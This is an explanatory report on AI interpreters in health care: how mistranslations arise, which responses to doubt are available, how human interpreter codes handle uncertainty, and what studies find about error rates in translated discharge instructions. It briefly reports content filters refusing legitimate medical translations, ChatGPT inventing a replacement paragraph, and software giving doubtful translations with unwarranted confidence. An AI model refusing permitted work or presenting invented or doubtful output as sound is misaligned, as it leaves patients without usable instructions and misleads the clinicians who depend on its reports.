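# How an AI interpreter should behave when a medical message may be mistranslated

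## What an AI interpreter does and how a mistranslation can harm

An AI interpreter is software that translates speech or text between a clinician and a patient who share no language, without a human translator. Hospitals and clinics use it for messages ranging from appointment reminders to instructions for taking a drug or caring for a wound. Usually nobody present understands both the original message and the translation, so a wrong translation can reach the patient without anyone noticing.

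Many patients need language help. In the United States, about 28.5 million people aged five and over (9% of that age group) spoke English less than "very well" in 2024, according to *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF. In KFF's 2023 survey of adults in this group, 30% reported difficulty understanding a provider's instructions in the previous three years. Spanish is the main language of 63% of the group and Chinese of 7%. Roughly a quarter speak a language outside the five most common, and they have the hardest time finding help.

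Professional interpreters improve care, but clinics often cannot get them. *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to cost, scheduling delays and a shortage of staff. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2026) found that agencies struggle to find interpreters for less common languages and rely too heavily on machine translation and ad hoc interpreters (untrained people, sometimes the patient's children, who step in when no professional is available). Some physicians have turned to AI. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 18% of respondents used AI translation services in their practice, up from 14% in 2024. Among physicians who considered such services relevant to their work, 57% already used them or expected to by the end of 2026.

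### Written text and live speech

An AI interpreter may translate written text or interpret live conversation. Written translation covers discharge instructions (the sheet a patient takes home from hospital, with the diagnosis, the medicines and what to do or avoid) and messages sent through a patient portal, the website or app where patients read results and write to their clinic. Live interpreting covers conversation in the room, by phone or by video. According to Haynes (2026) in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, a brief for the California Health Care Foundation, the main practical difference is that staff can prepare and correct a written translation in advance, while live interpreting leaves no time for human review.

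A written mistranslation can be harder to catch than a spoken one. A patient may read a discharge sheet several times at home, where no clinician is there to notice a puzzled look. A spoken error passes in a second, but the patient can ask about it immediately and the clinician can have the patient repeat the instruction back. Kokorelias and colleagues found that most studies cover written material and that evidence on real-time interpreting is sparse.

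The same review sorts messages by risk. Scheduling and general information carry the lowest risk, and the review accepts AI translation for them after basic checks. Consent discussions, complex diagnoses and end-of-life conversations carry the highest risk and require a professional. Routine discharge instructions are in between, and Kokorelias and colleagues would allow AI translation for them if the clinician or other staff verify it. This middle category is awkward because a patient's recovery can depend on a single line in a routine sheet, and the staff who are supposed to verify the translation often cannot read it.

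### The steps inside the system

Haynes describes the three steps an AI interpreter usually follows for speech. Speech recognition turns the speaker's words into text, a translation model translates the text into the other language, and a text-to-speech program reads the translation aloud. Written messages need only the translation step.

An error in one step carries into the next. If speech recognition drops a short word, the translation model receives a sentence that looks complete but has a different meaning, and may translate it accurately. The synthetic voice then reads it in the same even tone as everything else. A human interpreter who only partly heard the word could hesitate or ask the speaker to repeat it. In a three-step system, that uncertainty is lost unless the designers pass some measure of it along with the text.

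An AI interpreter can use either of two kinds of model to translate. A dedicated translation model learns mainly from sentences paired with their translations. A large language model (LLM), the technology behind general chatbots, learns from a vast body of general text and translates on request. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes how they differ. Neural translation models have typically translated each sentence without the rest of the document. LLMs can use the whole document, and a user can steer them with a few examples of the wording or formality wanted. The wider context can help with a discharge sheet, where a later line about crutches may clarify an ambiguous line above it.

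LLMs have historically been weaker in low-resource languages such as Somali, Tigrinya and Haitian Creole, which have little digital text to train on even if many people speak them. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation* (May 2026) found that most of the LLMs it tested still did markedly worse on pairs involving lower-resource languages. Systems built for translation, such as Google Translate, generally did better than general-purpose ones.

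Results with newer models look different. In *Hy-MT3* (November 2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team compared dedicated translation models, commercial services and current LLMs on 64 lower-resource languages. Two AI judges scored each output from 0 to 100 by checking it against a reference translation. For translation to and from English, Microsoft Translator scored 79, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 94 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 95. Both LLMs used a slower mode in which they reason before answering. Tencent's own new dedicated model scored 93 without that extra reasoning. So the particular model now matters more than its category. But the test used general rather than medical text, and an average over many sentences is weak evidence that any one instruction was translated correctly.

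### How a fluent sentence can be wrong

Translation researchers judge a translation separately on fluency, which is how well-formed it is in the reader's language, and adequacy, which is how much of the source's meaning it preserves. A translation can have either quality without the other, so one that reads well may still leave out the main point.

Medical translation needs a third measure, harm, because some lost meaning matters much more than the rest. Dropping "not" from an instruction can reverse it, whereas losing "please" does no damage. An error is harmful if it could delay or impair care or injure the patient, and researchers often grade such errors by severity, from clinically insignificant to life-threatening.

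Omitting a negation can reverse a medical instruction. Doctors use "strict non-weight bearing" to mean that a patient must put no weight at all on an injured or operated limb. When Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, ran medical sentences through Google Translate into Amharic and Tigrinya, one containing this phrase came out as "strict weight bearing". This was test material, so no patient acted on it, and a newer system might well translate the phrase correctly. The error is instructive because the result is an ordinary instruction that doctors give to other patients.

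Another error in the same tests would be easier for a patient to catch. An instruction to "wean down" a medication turned into one about cutting off breasts, and a patient who read that would probably phone the hospital. But a sentence saying that a disease had been progressing, which in medicine means getting worse, was translated as saying that it had been improving, and nothing in that translation would prompt a patient to call.

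Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested how well ordinary people notice such errors. They gave 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C., short Spanish messages with English translations and asked them to pick which of two pictures matched each message. One Spanish message meant "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages" and matched a picture of a decorated floor. Its English translation began "Write letters and signs", which suggested a picture of a wall covered in sticky notes. Visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when the translation contained a misleading error of meaning like this one. Those with some Spanish noticed awkward English but missed errors of meaning, and those with no Spanish did not reliably notice either.

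Visitors' confidence in their choices did not change significantly with the type of error either. Xiao and colleagues concluded that people who did not know the source language relied on the translations largely because they could not evaluate them, not because they assumed the output was correct. The stakes were low and the researchers had selected the errors, so the size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals. Still, a patient with a broken leg is no better able to check a translation than a museum visitor, despite having more reason to be careful.

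Omissions are also common. Tencent's team analysed 5,000 outputs of its previous translation model on real-world text and found omissions or additions in 21.2% of them. The team noted that such errors rarely show up as a lack of fluency. The new model cut that share by 74%, which would leave something missing or added in roughly one output in twenty. Most of those changes would be harmless in a medical document, but a reader who sees only the translation cannot tell which ones are not.

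### From the doctor's note to the patient's home

Suppose a surgeon repairs a broken ankle and types "strict non-weight bearing" in the discharge instructions, because putting weight on the leg could shift the bone or loosen the metalwork before the fracture heals. A nurse runs the instructions through the AI interpreter and prints one page in English and one in the patient's language. The nurse can confirm that the second page is in the right language and that the doses match, since the digits look the same on both. But no one on the ward except the patient can read the translated line about the leg.

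The patient reads that she must put weight on the leg. The translation kept the word "strict", which the surgeon added for safety, so she now has more reason to do what could injure her. When she stands on the leg at home, it hurts, but she may think the pain is part of the treatment. The more carefully she follows the sheet, the more damage she risks. The error will probably go unnoticed until her follow-up appointment, which may be weeks away.

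Some things could interrupt this sequence. If the hospital sent her home with crutches, she might ask why they contradict the sheet. A neighbour who reads English might compare the pages. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) describes clinicians who use back-translation (translating the output back into their own language to compare it with the original) or watch the patient's face and gestures for signs of understanding. Watching the patient would fail here because she understood the sentence she was given and would nod.

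### Five responses and their costs

A system that has some reason to doubt a translation can do one of five things instead of simply delivering it:

- It can flag the translation, by attaching a notice for the clinician or the patient that it may be wrong.
- It can ask the author of the message what an unclear word or phrase means.
- It can reword the message, by proposing a plainer version of the original for the author to approve and then translating that.
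- It can refuse, and deliver no translation.
- It can hand the message or the conversation over to a qualified human translator or interpreter.

Any of the five might have prevented the harm to the ankle patient. Each also has a drawback, which the system would have to accept on many correct translations.

An AI interpreter can easily flag a doubtful translation, but the reader still has to work out what to do about it. A patient who is warned in her own language that the line about her leg may be wrong still doesn't know whether to stand on it. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) cites experiments in which hiding doubtful translations made users uncomfortable, which suggests that people prefer warnings and guidance to a block. The paper adds that users then need to know how to recover from the error.

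Asking the clinician to clarify or reword a message takes their time, and the surgeon may be back in the operating theatre by the time someone prints the sheet. Asking also works best when the original was ambiguous. "Strict non-weight bearing" was clear to the surgeon who wrote it, who might reasonably answer that it means what it says. "Do not put any weight on your left leg" is easier for the model to translate, but someone still has to check that the second translation is better than the first.

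When an AI interpreter refuses to translate, the patient is left with an English page or a relative's guess at what it means. Software can also refuse for reasons unrelated to translation quality. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that four LLMs produced 702 of 704 requested translations of medical documents. A content filter blocked the other two, probably because of anatomical or disease-related words. Such failures were rare, but the documents most likely to trigger a filter concern subjects like reproductive cancers and sexually transmitted infections, which patients may already find hard to raise.

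Handing over to a human translator costs money and takes time. Haynes reports typical prices of 10 to 30 cents a word for document translation and 2 to 5 dollars a minute for phone interpreting, so translating a 500-word discharge sheet would cost 50 to 150 dollars. The patient may be waiting to go home while the clinic looks for a translator. The search takes longest, and may fail, for low-resource languages, where the software has also been least reliable.

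Delivering the translation as it stands causes the clinic no trouble that day. If the translation is wrong, the patient may be injured, and the clinic may never learn why. Holding every sheet for a human translator would protect the patient whose instruction was reversed, but it would also delay every patient whose sheet was right or send some of them home with nothing they could read. A good choice depends on how likely an error is, how badly it could hurt this patient, and how soon someone who reads both languages could check the page.

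## What human interpreters must do when they are unsure

When human interpreters are unsure, they have to choose between speaking up and carrying on, and their professional bodies have written rules for that choice. In the United States, the main rules come from the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), a non-profit that issued a code of ethics in 2004 and more detailed standards of practice in 2005. The California Healthcare Interpreting Association (CHIA) also has standards. The Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT) has a code that covers all interpreting and written translation, and many Australian agencies hold non-members to it.

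The reasoning behind these duties fits an AI interpreter closely. NCIHC's *A National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care* (2004) is based on the observation that the interpreter is usually the only person present who understands both sides. This gives interpreters power over the conversation and a greater duty to watch for their own mistakes, because nobody else can.

NCIHC surveyed working interpreters before finalizing the text and received about 500 replies. The respondents agreed strongly on the principles but disagreed about the commentary, which explained how to apply them in a consultation. NCIHC is now revising both documents. It has posted the *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)* online and collected comments for a final version.

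### The duties that bear on doubt

All of these codes require accuracy. NCIHC requires interpreters to convey the whole message without additions, omissions or distortions, including remarks that seem rude or irrelevant. AUSIT (2012) also forbids interpreters to soften or strengthen what someone says. In court and in psychological assessments, AUSIT expects them to preserve hesitations and leave unclear statements unclear. Software that turns a patient's halting answer into a confident sentence would break that rule, even if it kept every fact.

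In *Rules of Professional Conduct*, Viezzi compared more than 20 interpreters' codes and judged that their accuracy rules seem sound at first but are inherently fuzzy. When a word has no counterpart in the other language, NCIHC advises interpreters to help the speaker explain the idea rather than settle for a near match.

An interpreter who does not understand something must ask. AUSIT tells interpreters to request repetition, rephrasing or an explanation, "where circumstances permit". NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, part of the revision draft, says interpreters should check whether they are fully confident that they understood, so even slight doubt is reason to ask. For instance, they may ask a doctor to spell an unfamiliar drug name. In one scenario, a doctor tells a family that a patient will have "comfort measures only". The interpreter knows the phrase but asks whether it means stopping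 curative treatment, starting hospice care or only managing pain, because the family would hear something different in each case.

CHIA (2017) recommends fewer interruptions when the listener, rather than the interpreter, may be confused. Unless communication is seriously impaired, it prefers that interpreters wait until the patient or clinician asks for help, so that the two can sort it out themselves. An AI interpreter should ask at once when it cannot make sense of a phrase, because nobody else in the room is likely to notice the problem. It can usually wait if the patient merely looks puzzled, since the doctor may already be explaining.

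Interpreters normally speak in the first person, so a patient who hears "I want to see you in two weeks" takes it as the doctor's sentence. An interpreter must therefore say when they are speaking for themselves. NCIHC's *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005) gives the example of an interpreter who tells everyone present that the interpreter did not understand and will ask for an explanation. AUSIT also tells interpreters to inform all participants of what is happening. Interpreters call this transparency. Without it, a doctor who sees the patient and interpreter talking does not know whether the patient is describing a symptom.

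The codes also require interpreters to admit mistakes. CHIA wants them to reveal and correct errors as soon as they recognise them, and AUSIT wants them to do so promptly. The 2004 NCIHC code limits the duty to errors of substance. NCIHC's revision draft gives interpreters more discretion over timing. They should weigh how much an error matters to the purpose of the visit and whether this is the right moment to correct it. The draft also covers cases where something said later reveals that an earlier word choice was wrong.

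An interpreter who lacks the skills for a job must tell the people involved. AUSIT requires interpreters to inform the client immediately if the job turns out to need expertise they lack, and then to withdraw or find another acceptable solution. CHIA has them disclose limits in their skills and consider declining the work. In the NCIHC draft, interpreters refuse to accept a language that is only "close enough" to the patient's. If staff call a Spanish interpreter for a patient whose language is Quechua, the interpreter should say that the patient needs someone who speaks Quechua.

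Withdrawing is not always best for the patient, though. When no interpreter for the patient's preferred language is immediately available, the NCIHC draft has the interpreter offer to do their best until one is. An interpreter who is unfamiliar with a regional variety and has no better-qualified colleague to call should warn everyone that they may need to ask for clarification more often. Continuing depends on this warning, because a patient and clinician who know the interpreting is shaky can speak more slowly, repeat themselves or put off a decision.

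AUSIT's rules for written translation fit a discharge sheet more closely. Translators may take on work beyond their competence if someone with the relevant knowledge will revise it. They should also tell the client about ambiguities, factual errors or imprecise terms in the original, unless the client needs an exact reproduction. A translator who had doubts about "strict non-weight bearing" could phone the ward before delivering the translation. A reviser's changes go back to the original translator for approval, and translators are no longer responsible for a text that someone alters after delivery without their knowledge.

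### The dispute over the interpreter's role

Interpreters disagree about how far these duties extend. Under the conduit model, which CHIA traces to the ideal of the court interpreter, the interpreter passes messages on unchanged. This appeals because it leaves the patient and the doctor in charge of what they say to each other. An interpreter who edits, advises or takes sides uses a power that neither of them can check.

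CHIA rejects the model, on the grounds that words and concepts do not match one to one across languages and that the interpreter is plainly present in the conversation. It describes four roles, in order of rising difficulty and controversy:

- The message converter carries meaning across without unnecessary changes.
- The message clarifier steps in when a word or phrase may have confused someone, including the interpreter.
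- The cultural clarifier points out when different beliefs or customs may be causing a misunderstanding.
- The patient advocate acts to change something for the sake of the patient's health.

*Medical Interpreting Standards of Practice* (2010), from the Massachusetts group that is now the International Medical Interpreters Association, makes a similar argument. If a visit needs only conversion from one language to the other, the interpreter's job ends there. But a medical interview depends on nuance and hidden assumptions, so an interpreter cannot be merely a "black box converter".

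AUSIT limits interpreters much more closely to relaying what is said. Its members do not advocate, guide or advise while interpreting, and they do not vouch for participants' understanding, which AUSIT leaves to the participants. *Rewriting the AUSIT Code of Ethics* describes extensive debate about practitioners' role, conduct and autonomy during the code's revision. AUSIT allows some flexibility in hospitals, where interpreters follow the institution's duty-of-care policies alongside the code.

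The two views differ on the ankle patient from the previous section. Suppose a human interpreter correctly translates "put no weight on your leg," and the patient nods and then stands up on it. An interpreter in CHIA's clarifier role would say that there may have been a misunderstanding, while one who kept strictly to the conduit model would wait for the doctor to notice. But either interpreter would have to speak up if they had misheard the instruction. AUSIT insists on narrow boundaries, but it still requires its members to ask when something is unclear and to correct their own mistakes. The dispute therefore concerns what an interpreter should do about problems that come from someone else, and it does not support a system that stays silent about its own doubts.

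The 2004 NCIHC code allows interpreters to advocate for a patient when the patient's health, well-being or dignity is at risk and less intrusive steps have failed. The revision draft is stricter about advocacy during a visit. It requires objective and verifiable evidence of serious, imminent and avoidable harm, and the problem must persist after the interpreter has raised it with the person who could fix it. CHIA treats advocacy as optional because a clinician may resent the interpreter and give the patient worse care, or the interpreter may take over a decision that belonged to the patient.

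Some US trainers, including the Cross Cultural Health Care Program in Seattle, teach the interpreter's roles as a sequence of steps. CHIA describes this approach, "incremental intervention," as increasing the interpreter's involvement in the conversation with each step. An AI interpreter could do something similar by asking a question before it rewords anything and rewording before it stops the conversation. This would not require settling the argument about advocacy.

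NCIHC has moved away from fixed rules. In its *Introduction to the Revised Code*, interpreters choose the action most likely to produce a good outcome in the situation, guided by shared values. This approach suits an experienced professional who can explain the choice afterwards, but it is much harder to build into software or to audit. A hospital can test whether a system asks about every unknown drug name, but there is no obvious way to test whether it follows a rule like "interrupt when it serves the goals of the encounter".

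### How often human interpreters get it wrong

The codes describe what interpreters should do, but trained people still make mistakes. *Errors in Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences in Pediatric Encounters* (Flores and colleagues, 2003) examined audiotapes of 13 visits to a paediatric clinic in which someone interpreted between Spanish and English. The transcripts contained 396 errors, or about 31 a visit, and roughly half were omissions. The researchers judged that 63% of the errors could have had clinical consequences.

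Some of the visits had hospital interpreters, and the others had ad hoc interpreters, including nurses, social workers and an 11-year-old sibling. Of the hospital interpreters' errors, 53% had potential clinical consequences, compared with 77% of the ad hoc interpreters' errors. One interpreter left out a question about drug allergies. Another told a mother to put the oral antibiotic amoxicillin into her child's ears.

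In a larger study, *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences*, Flores, Abreu and colleagues (2012) recorded 57 visits to two paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. Of these, 20 had a professional interpreter, 27 had an untrained, ad hoc interpreter and 10 had none. They found 1,884 errors and judged that 18% could have had clinical consequences. The share was 12% with professionals and 22% with ad hoc interpreters, which was no better than the 20% when there was no interpreter and the speakers relied on what they knew of each other's language.

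Among professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of training, 2% of errors had potential consequences, compared with 12% among those with less training. Years of experience were not associated with this percentage.

Nápoles and colleagues (2015) compared professional and ad hoc interpreters in recorded visits by Spanish-speaking patients. The ad hoc interpreters made more errors, and professionals working by video did about as well as those in the room. Video is therefore useful for handing over a conversation when the interpretation is in doubt, because a clinic can reach an interpreter by video far sooner than it can bring one to the bedside.

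This evidence is modest. The samples were small and the language was Spanish. The "potential" consequences are coders' judgements rather than observed injuries. The hospitals did not assign interpreters at random, so one group may have had the harder visits. The figure fell from 63% to 18% between the two Flores studies, so neither should be treated as the human error rate.

Readers also can't compare these percentages with the usual results for machine translation, because Flores and colleagues reported what share of errors might matter, while translation studies often report what share of sentences or documents contain a harmful error. An interpreter who made many trivial errors would look good on the first measure.

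An AI interpreter that hands a doubtful sentence to a trained professional has probably helped the patient, but if the sentence goes to a relative, the clinic may have swapped one unreliable translation for another. UCSF's *Health Care Interpreters in California* (2003) says that ad hoc interpreters may be better than nobody, but that staff from administration or housekeeping often lack the medical vocabulary. Many patients used to rely on ad hoc interpreters. CHIA cites a 1997 survey of 495 primary care physicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, in which trained interpreters worked in only 6% of visits with patients who did not speak English. Family members interpreted in 36% of those visits, and nobody did in 11%.

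### Which duties software can take on

NCIHC has already adapted its code into questions for hospitals to ask vendors of AI interpreting. Roat (2024) set them out in *Guidance For Healthcare Organizations Evaluating the Potential Use of AI-generated Interpreting*, and the NCIHC board ratified them in July 2024. Many follow the duties above. For example, hospitals can ask how the AI monitors its own output, how it clarifies an unintelligible remark so that both speaker and listener know what it is doing, and how it notices that a listener has not understood. Roat set no pass marks, so a hospital still has to decide which answers are good enough.

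Asking and announcing are the easiest duties to transfer to software. It can ask the clinician a question before it translates, if its designers have given it a way to do so. Making clear who is speaking takes more care, because a patient can't tell the doctor's words from the system's own questions if both are read in the same synthetic voice. A second voice or a short spoken preface would serve the same purpose as the human interpreter's announcement.

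An AI system can carry out both duties only if it has some sign that it is in doubt. Lopez Vera (2026) argues in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* that it usually has none, because translation models are not designed to detect when they are likely to fail and deliver everything with the same apparent confidence. She imagines a patient who describes chest tightness with an idiom that means "pressure" but that the software translates as "discomfort". The clinician takes the symptom as benign and delays further tests. A professional interpreter would have asked what the patient meant.

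Lopez Vera's article is a viewpoint with no data of its own, and the claim is too broad if it means that software cannot estimate its own reliability. Quality estimation, which automatically scores a translation without a correct one to compare it with, is meant to do this. But a score helps only if the product acts on it, and her example would be hard for any detector to catch because "discomfort" is a plausible thing for a patient to say.

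An AI interpreter can meet the duty to correct errors more easily in live speech than on paper. A system that rereads the conversation as it goes could notice that a later remark contradicts an earlier translation, and say so. By the time anyone spots a mistake in a discharge sheet, the patient has taken it home, so the hospital would need a record of which patients received which text, and somebody would have to phone them.

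Of a human interpreter's duties, noticing confusion is the hardest to carry over to an AI. CHIA expects interpreters to watch for signs such as a frown or a hesitation. A system that receives only sound or text can't see a frown, and nobody is watching when a patient reads a translated sheet at home. AUSIT takes a narrower view and leaves understanding to the participants, but that assumes the clinician checks for it. Kokorelias and colleagues explicitly give clinicians this job. They recommend teach-back, in which patients explain the instruction in their own words, and for high-risk conversations a stop-rule that requires deferring to a professional interpreter if comprehension is uncertain. If the AI interpreter also translates the patient's answer, an error there can hide the original mistake or raise a false alarm.

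A human interpreter relies on self-knowledge to recognize their limits. Software designers could partly replace this with a fixed list of tested languages and kinds of message, and have the system decline the rest. The list would not catch the harder cases in the NCIHC draft, such as a patient who answers in Spanish but would be far more comfortable in a Mayan language. A human interpreter may hear this in the patient's speech and ask, but software set to Spanish may simply carry on, so Roat also has hospitals ask how a product handles dialects missing from its training data.

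Professional discipline does not carry over to AI interpreters. Clients can report a breach of the code to AUSIT, which investigates complaints, and an interpreter who commits to the code accepts that process. No professional body can sanction a translation model, and a model has no licence or reputation to protect. Roat advises hospitals to ask vendors who will be liable for a wrong interpretation. Kokorelias and colleagues found that responsibility remains unclear and could involve clinicians, hospitals, developers or regulators. Individual discipline would also be a poor fit because a faulty release of a widely used product repeats the same mistake wherever it runs, whereas a careless interpreter harms the patients of one hospital. The useful sanction is to withdraw the product or block a language, and a hospital can write the power to do so into its contract.

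### The professional bodies on AI interpreting

NCIHC has not rejected AI outright. Roat wrote that it could improve the quality and efficiency of human language services, but that the council had significant concerns about moving to services without humans. Hospitals should let patients and clinicians choose a qualified human interpreter every time, plan how to switch to one mid-session, and track errors. Some of the technical assumptions are outdated, including Roat's view that AI could not do sight translation (reading a written document aloud in another language). Current models that accept images can do this.

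The SAFE AI Task Force, a coalition of interpreters, language companies and certifiers, issued guidance in June 2024. Its principles include human oversight and the autonomy, safety and well-being of the people who use the service. In slides, the SAFE-AI Task Force (2024) described oversight as clear protocols for supervising AI systems and defined responsibility for decisions made with their help. One of its members, Allen (2024), wrote that the aim was to shape the technology, not halt it, by working out where AI can safely widen access and where the risks outweigh the benefits. She also wrote that large language models could not replace a human interpreter's skill with nuanced, culturally sensitive communication.

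These groups have a stake in the answer, since many of their members earn their living from interpreting. Their statements about what AI cannot do also date from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Their questions are more useful than their predictions. For example, a hospital can check for itself in an afternoon whether a product tells both parties when it is asking for clarification.

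In August 2025 the SAFE AI Task Force (2025) released the first part of a three-part toolkit of practical checklists, made with the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology. The toolkit is meant to help organisations decide when to use AI, when to combine it with people and when to reserve a conversation for a qualified interpreter. NCIHC's revision draft addresses human interpreters and treats AI mainly as a tool they will encounter at work. It says that any note-taking software they use should protect patients' privacy, and that they should learn about the AI that clinicians use for documentation.

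## How often translated discharge instructions contain harmful errors

Most of the evidence on machine translation in hospitals concerns written discharge instructions, which researchers can collect, translate and have bilingual people check without time pressure. Reported rates of harmful errors range from zero to 97%. Much of that variation comes from the language, and a good deal of the rest comes from what the researchers counted (sentences, passages or whole sheets), which program they tested and who checked the translations.

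### From Google Translate to ChatGPT

In 2017 Google changed the method behind Google Translate and claimed a significant improvement. *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) tested the new version on 100 sets of instructions, 647 sentences in all, that emergency department staff had typed for individual patients. Bilingual translators turned the Spanish and Chinese output back into English, and two clinicians compared the result with the original. They judged 92% of the Spanish sentences and 81% of the Chinese ones accurate. Errors that could cause clinically significant or life-threatening harm appeared in 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones.

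One of the worst errors came from the word "hold", which in medical English means to stop taking a medicine. The instruction was to "hold" the kidney medicine until speaking to a kidney doctor. It was translated as keeping the medicine in Spanish and as continuing to take it in Chinese. In another case, "low back strain" was mistyped as "low back stain", and both translations described a mark on the patient's back. An English reader would have recognized the typo. Sentences with spelling or grammar errors had about 2.6 times the odds of mistranslation in both languages.

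The risk was also higher in sentences about medication, where 6% of the Spanish translations and 16% of the Chinese ones had the potential for harm. The average for a sheet therefore understates the danger in its dosing instructions. Khoong and colleagues did not test human translators, so the study does not show how a professional would have done on the same 647 sentences.

Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, added five more languages. They asked 20 native speakers who did not work in health care to explain 20 translated instructions in English. The volunteers understood the intended meaning of 94% of the Spanish translations, 82% of the Chinese and 55% of the Armenian. One Armenian translation replaced ibuprofen, recommended for pain, with an anti-tank missile. A Chinese translation replaced Coumadin,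 a blood thinner, with soybean. The original instruction was to stop taking Coumadin because the patient's level was too high, so a patient who followed the Chinese version would have stopped eating soybeans and might have kept taking the drug.

Only two Armenian speakers took part, and the 55% is based on 40 judgements, with a confidence interval from 38% to 71%. The volunteers were also fluent in English and had lived in the United States for 23 years on average, so a recent immigrant might have understood less.

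Ryan Brewster and colleagues compared ChatGPT with Google Translate and professional translators on 20 standardised paediatric instructions in Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Haitian Creole, according to a summary from the American Academy of Pediatrics (2024). In Spanish and Portuguese, both programs had low rates of clinically significant errors, similar to those of the professionals. But in Haitian Creole, the rates were 33.3% for ChatGPT, 23.3% for Google Translate and 8.3% for the professionals, according to Medical Xpress (2024).

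A large language model can also invent text, which Google Translate did not do. In May 2023, for *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate*, Rao, McGee and Seideman ran two urology handouts through Google Translate and the older GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. In Russian and in Vietnamese, ChatGPT dropped the last paragraph of the instructions for care after circumcision and made up a replacement.

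### The Seattle Children's Hospital study

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most careful comparisons so far. It took place at Seattle Children's Hospital, where fear of invented text influenced the choice of software. The hospital's informatics leaders strongly preferred a dedicated translation model, Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, to a large language model, and its language staff also preferred the dedicated model's output in a small trial.

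The team tried to adapt the model by giving it professionally translated documents from the hospital's own files: 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Bilingual staff compared the results blind and found that only the Vietnamese translations improved. The vendor did not offer this option for Somali, the language in which the model later did worst.

Martos and colleagues then took 34 discharge instructions the hospital had issued to patients between May 2023 and May 2024. Professional translators and the AI each translated them into Spanish, Vietnamese, Simplified Chinese and Somali. The team divided the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words, and other professional translators scored each section without knowing who or what had translated it. The same person scored both versions of each section.

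The raters gave marks from 1 to 5 for fluency, adequacy, meaning and the severity of errors. The severity scale ran from worst to best:

- A score of 1 meant that the error could harm the patient. One sheet told parents to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, before each feeding. The translation told them to check a test tube.
- A score of 2 meant that it could impair care. After surgery, "changes in sensation" became "changes in poetry".
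- A score of 3 meant that it could delay care. In a list of reasons to call the heart specialist, the word for limping came out unintelligible.
- A score of 4 meant that the effect was unclear, as when "lethargy" became "excessive sleeping".
- A score of 5 meant no effect. One translation dropped the words "on-call" from a line about phoning the orthopaedic resident.

Martos and colleagues counted a score of 1, 2 or 3 as clinically impactful. If a translator could not tell what an error would do to a patient, two paediatricians decided.

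The scale measures what could happen if the patient acted on the error, not whether she would notice it. A parent who reads about changes in poetry will probably suspect the translation, but another error that scored 1 would be much harder to spot. The English instructions for a child in the "yellow zone" were to take rescue medicines to keep from getting worse, but the translation ended after "I do not feel good."

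The team used a non-inferiority test to check whether the AI was worse than the professionals by more than a margin fixed in advance, 0.2 points on the five-point scale. The AI passed only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the average gap stayed below 0.2. In Spanish, it passed on adequacy and severity but was clearly worse on fluency. It also failed on meaning, where the average gap was 0.08 points but the interval reached exactly 0.20. In the other three languages, the AI failed on every measure, and in Somali it trailed the professionals by about two points on severity.

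The team also reported how many sections, and how many whole sheets, contained a clinically impactful error:

| Language | Sections, AI | Sections, professional | Whole sheets, AI | Whole sheets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82.4% | 38.2% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97.1% | 32.4% |

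The raters thought more than half of the professionally translated Chinese sheets had an error that could affect care, so human translation is a better choice than AI in that language, but not a safe one. An AI translation that is no worse than a professional's may therefore still be unsafe. The Spanish AI output came close to the professional standard, but about one sheet in four still had an error that could affect care.

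A hospital can act on these rates even if it cannot detect individual errors. A warning printed on every sheet from this model would have been justified for 33 of the 34 Somali sheets but 8 of the 34 Spanish ones, and most Spanish-speaking patients would have learned to distrust a sheet that was fine.

The study's main limitation is that it tested one product. Results from a dedicated translation model of that period are a poor guide to how a large language model would perform, and because the product was adapted to one hospital, they are harder to reproduce elsewhere. Blinding was also imperfect, because raters may have recognised the AI's style. Different people scored each language, so the comparison between AI and professional translations within a language is more reliable than the ranking of languages.

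### How 7% of sections becomes 23.5% of sheets

In the Spanish row, the AI and the professionals had the same rate by section, but the AI's rate by sheet was twice the professionals'.

The AI and professional Spanish translations each had impactful errors in 10 of 148 sections. In the AI translations, those sections were spread over 8 of the 34 sheets (23.5%). In the professional translations, they fell in only 4 sheets (11.8%), so at least one of those sheets had three or more bad sections. The count by sheet is what matters for patients, because each family takes home one sheet, and a single bad line may be enough to hurt them. With only 34 sheets, though, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.22).

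Longer sheets are much more likely to contain a harmful error. If a fraction *p* of sections contain one, and errors fall independently, the chance that a sheet of *n* sections has at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The Seattle sheets averaged about 4.4 sections. With *p* at 6.8%, the formula gives 26%, close to the 23.5% that the raters found. The longest sheet had 1,177 words, or about 15 sections or more, and the same error rate would give it a chance of about 65%.

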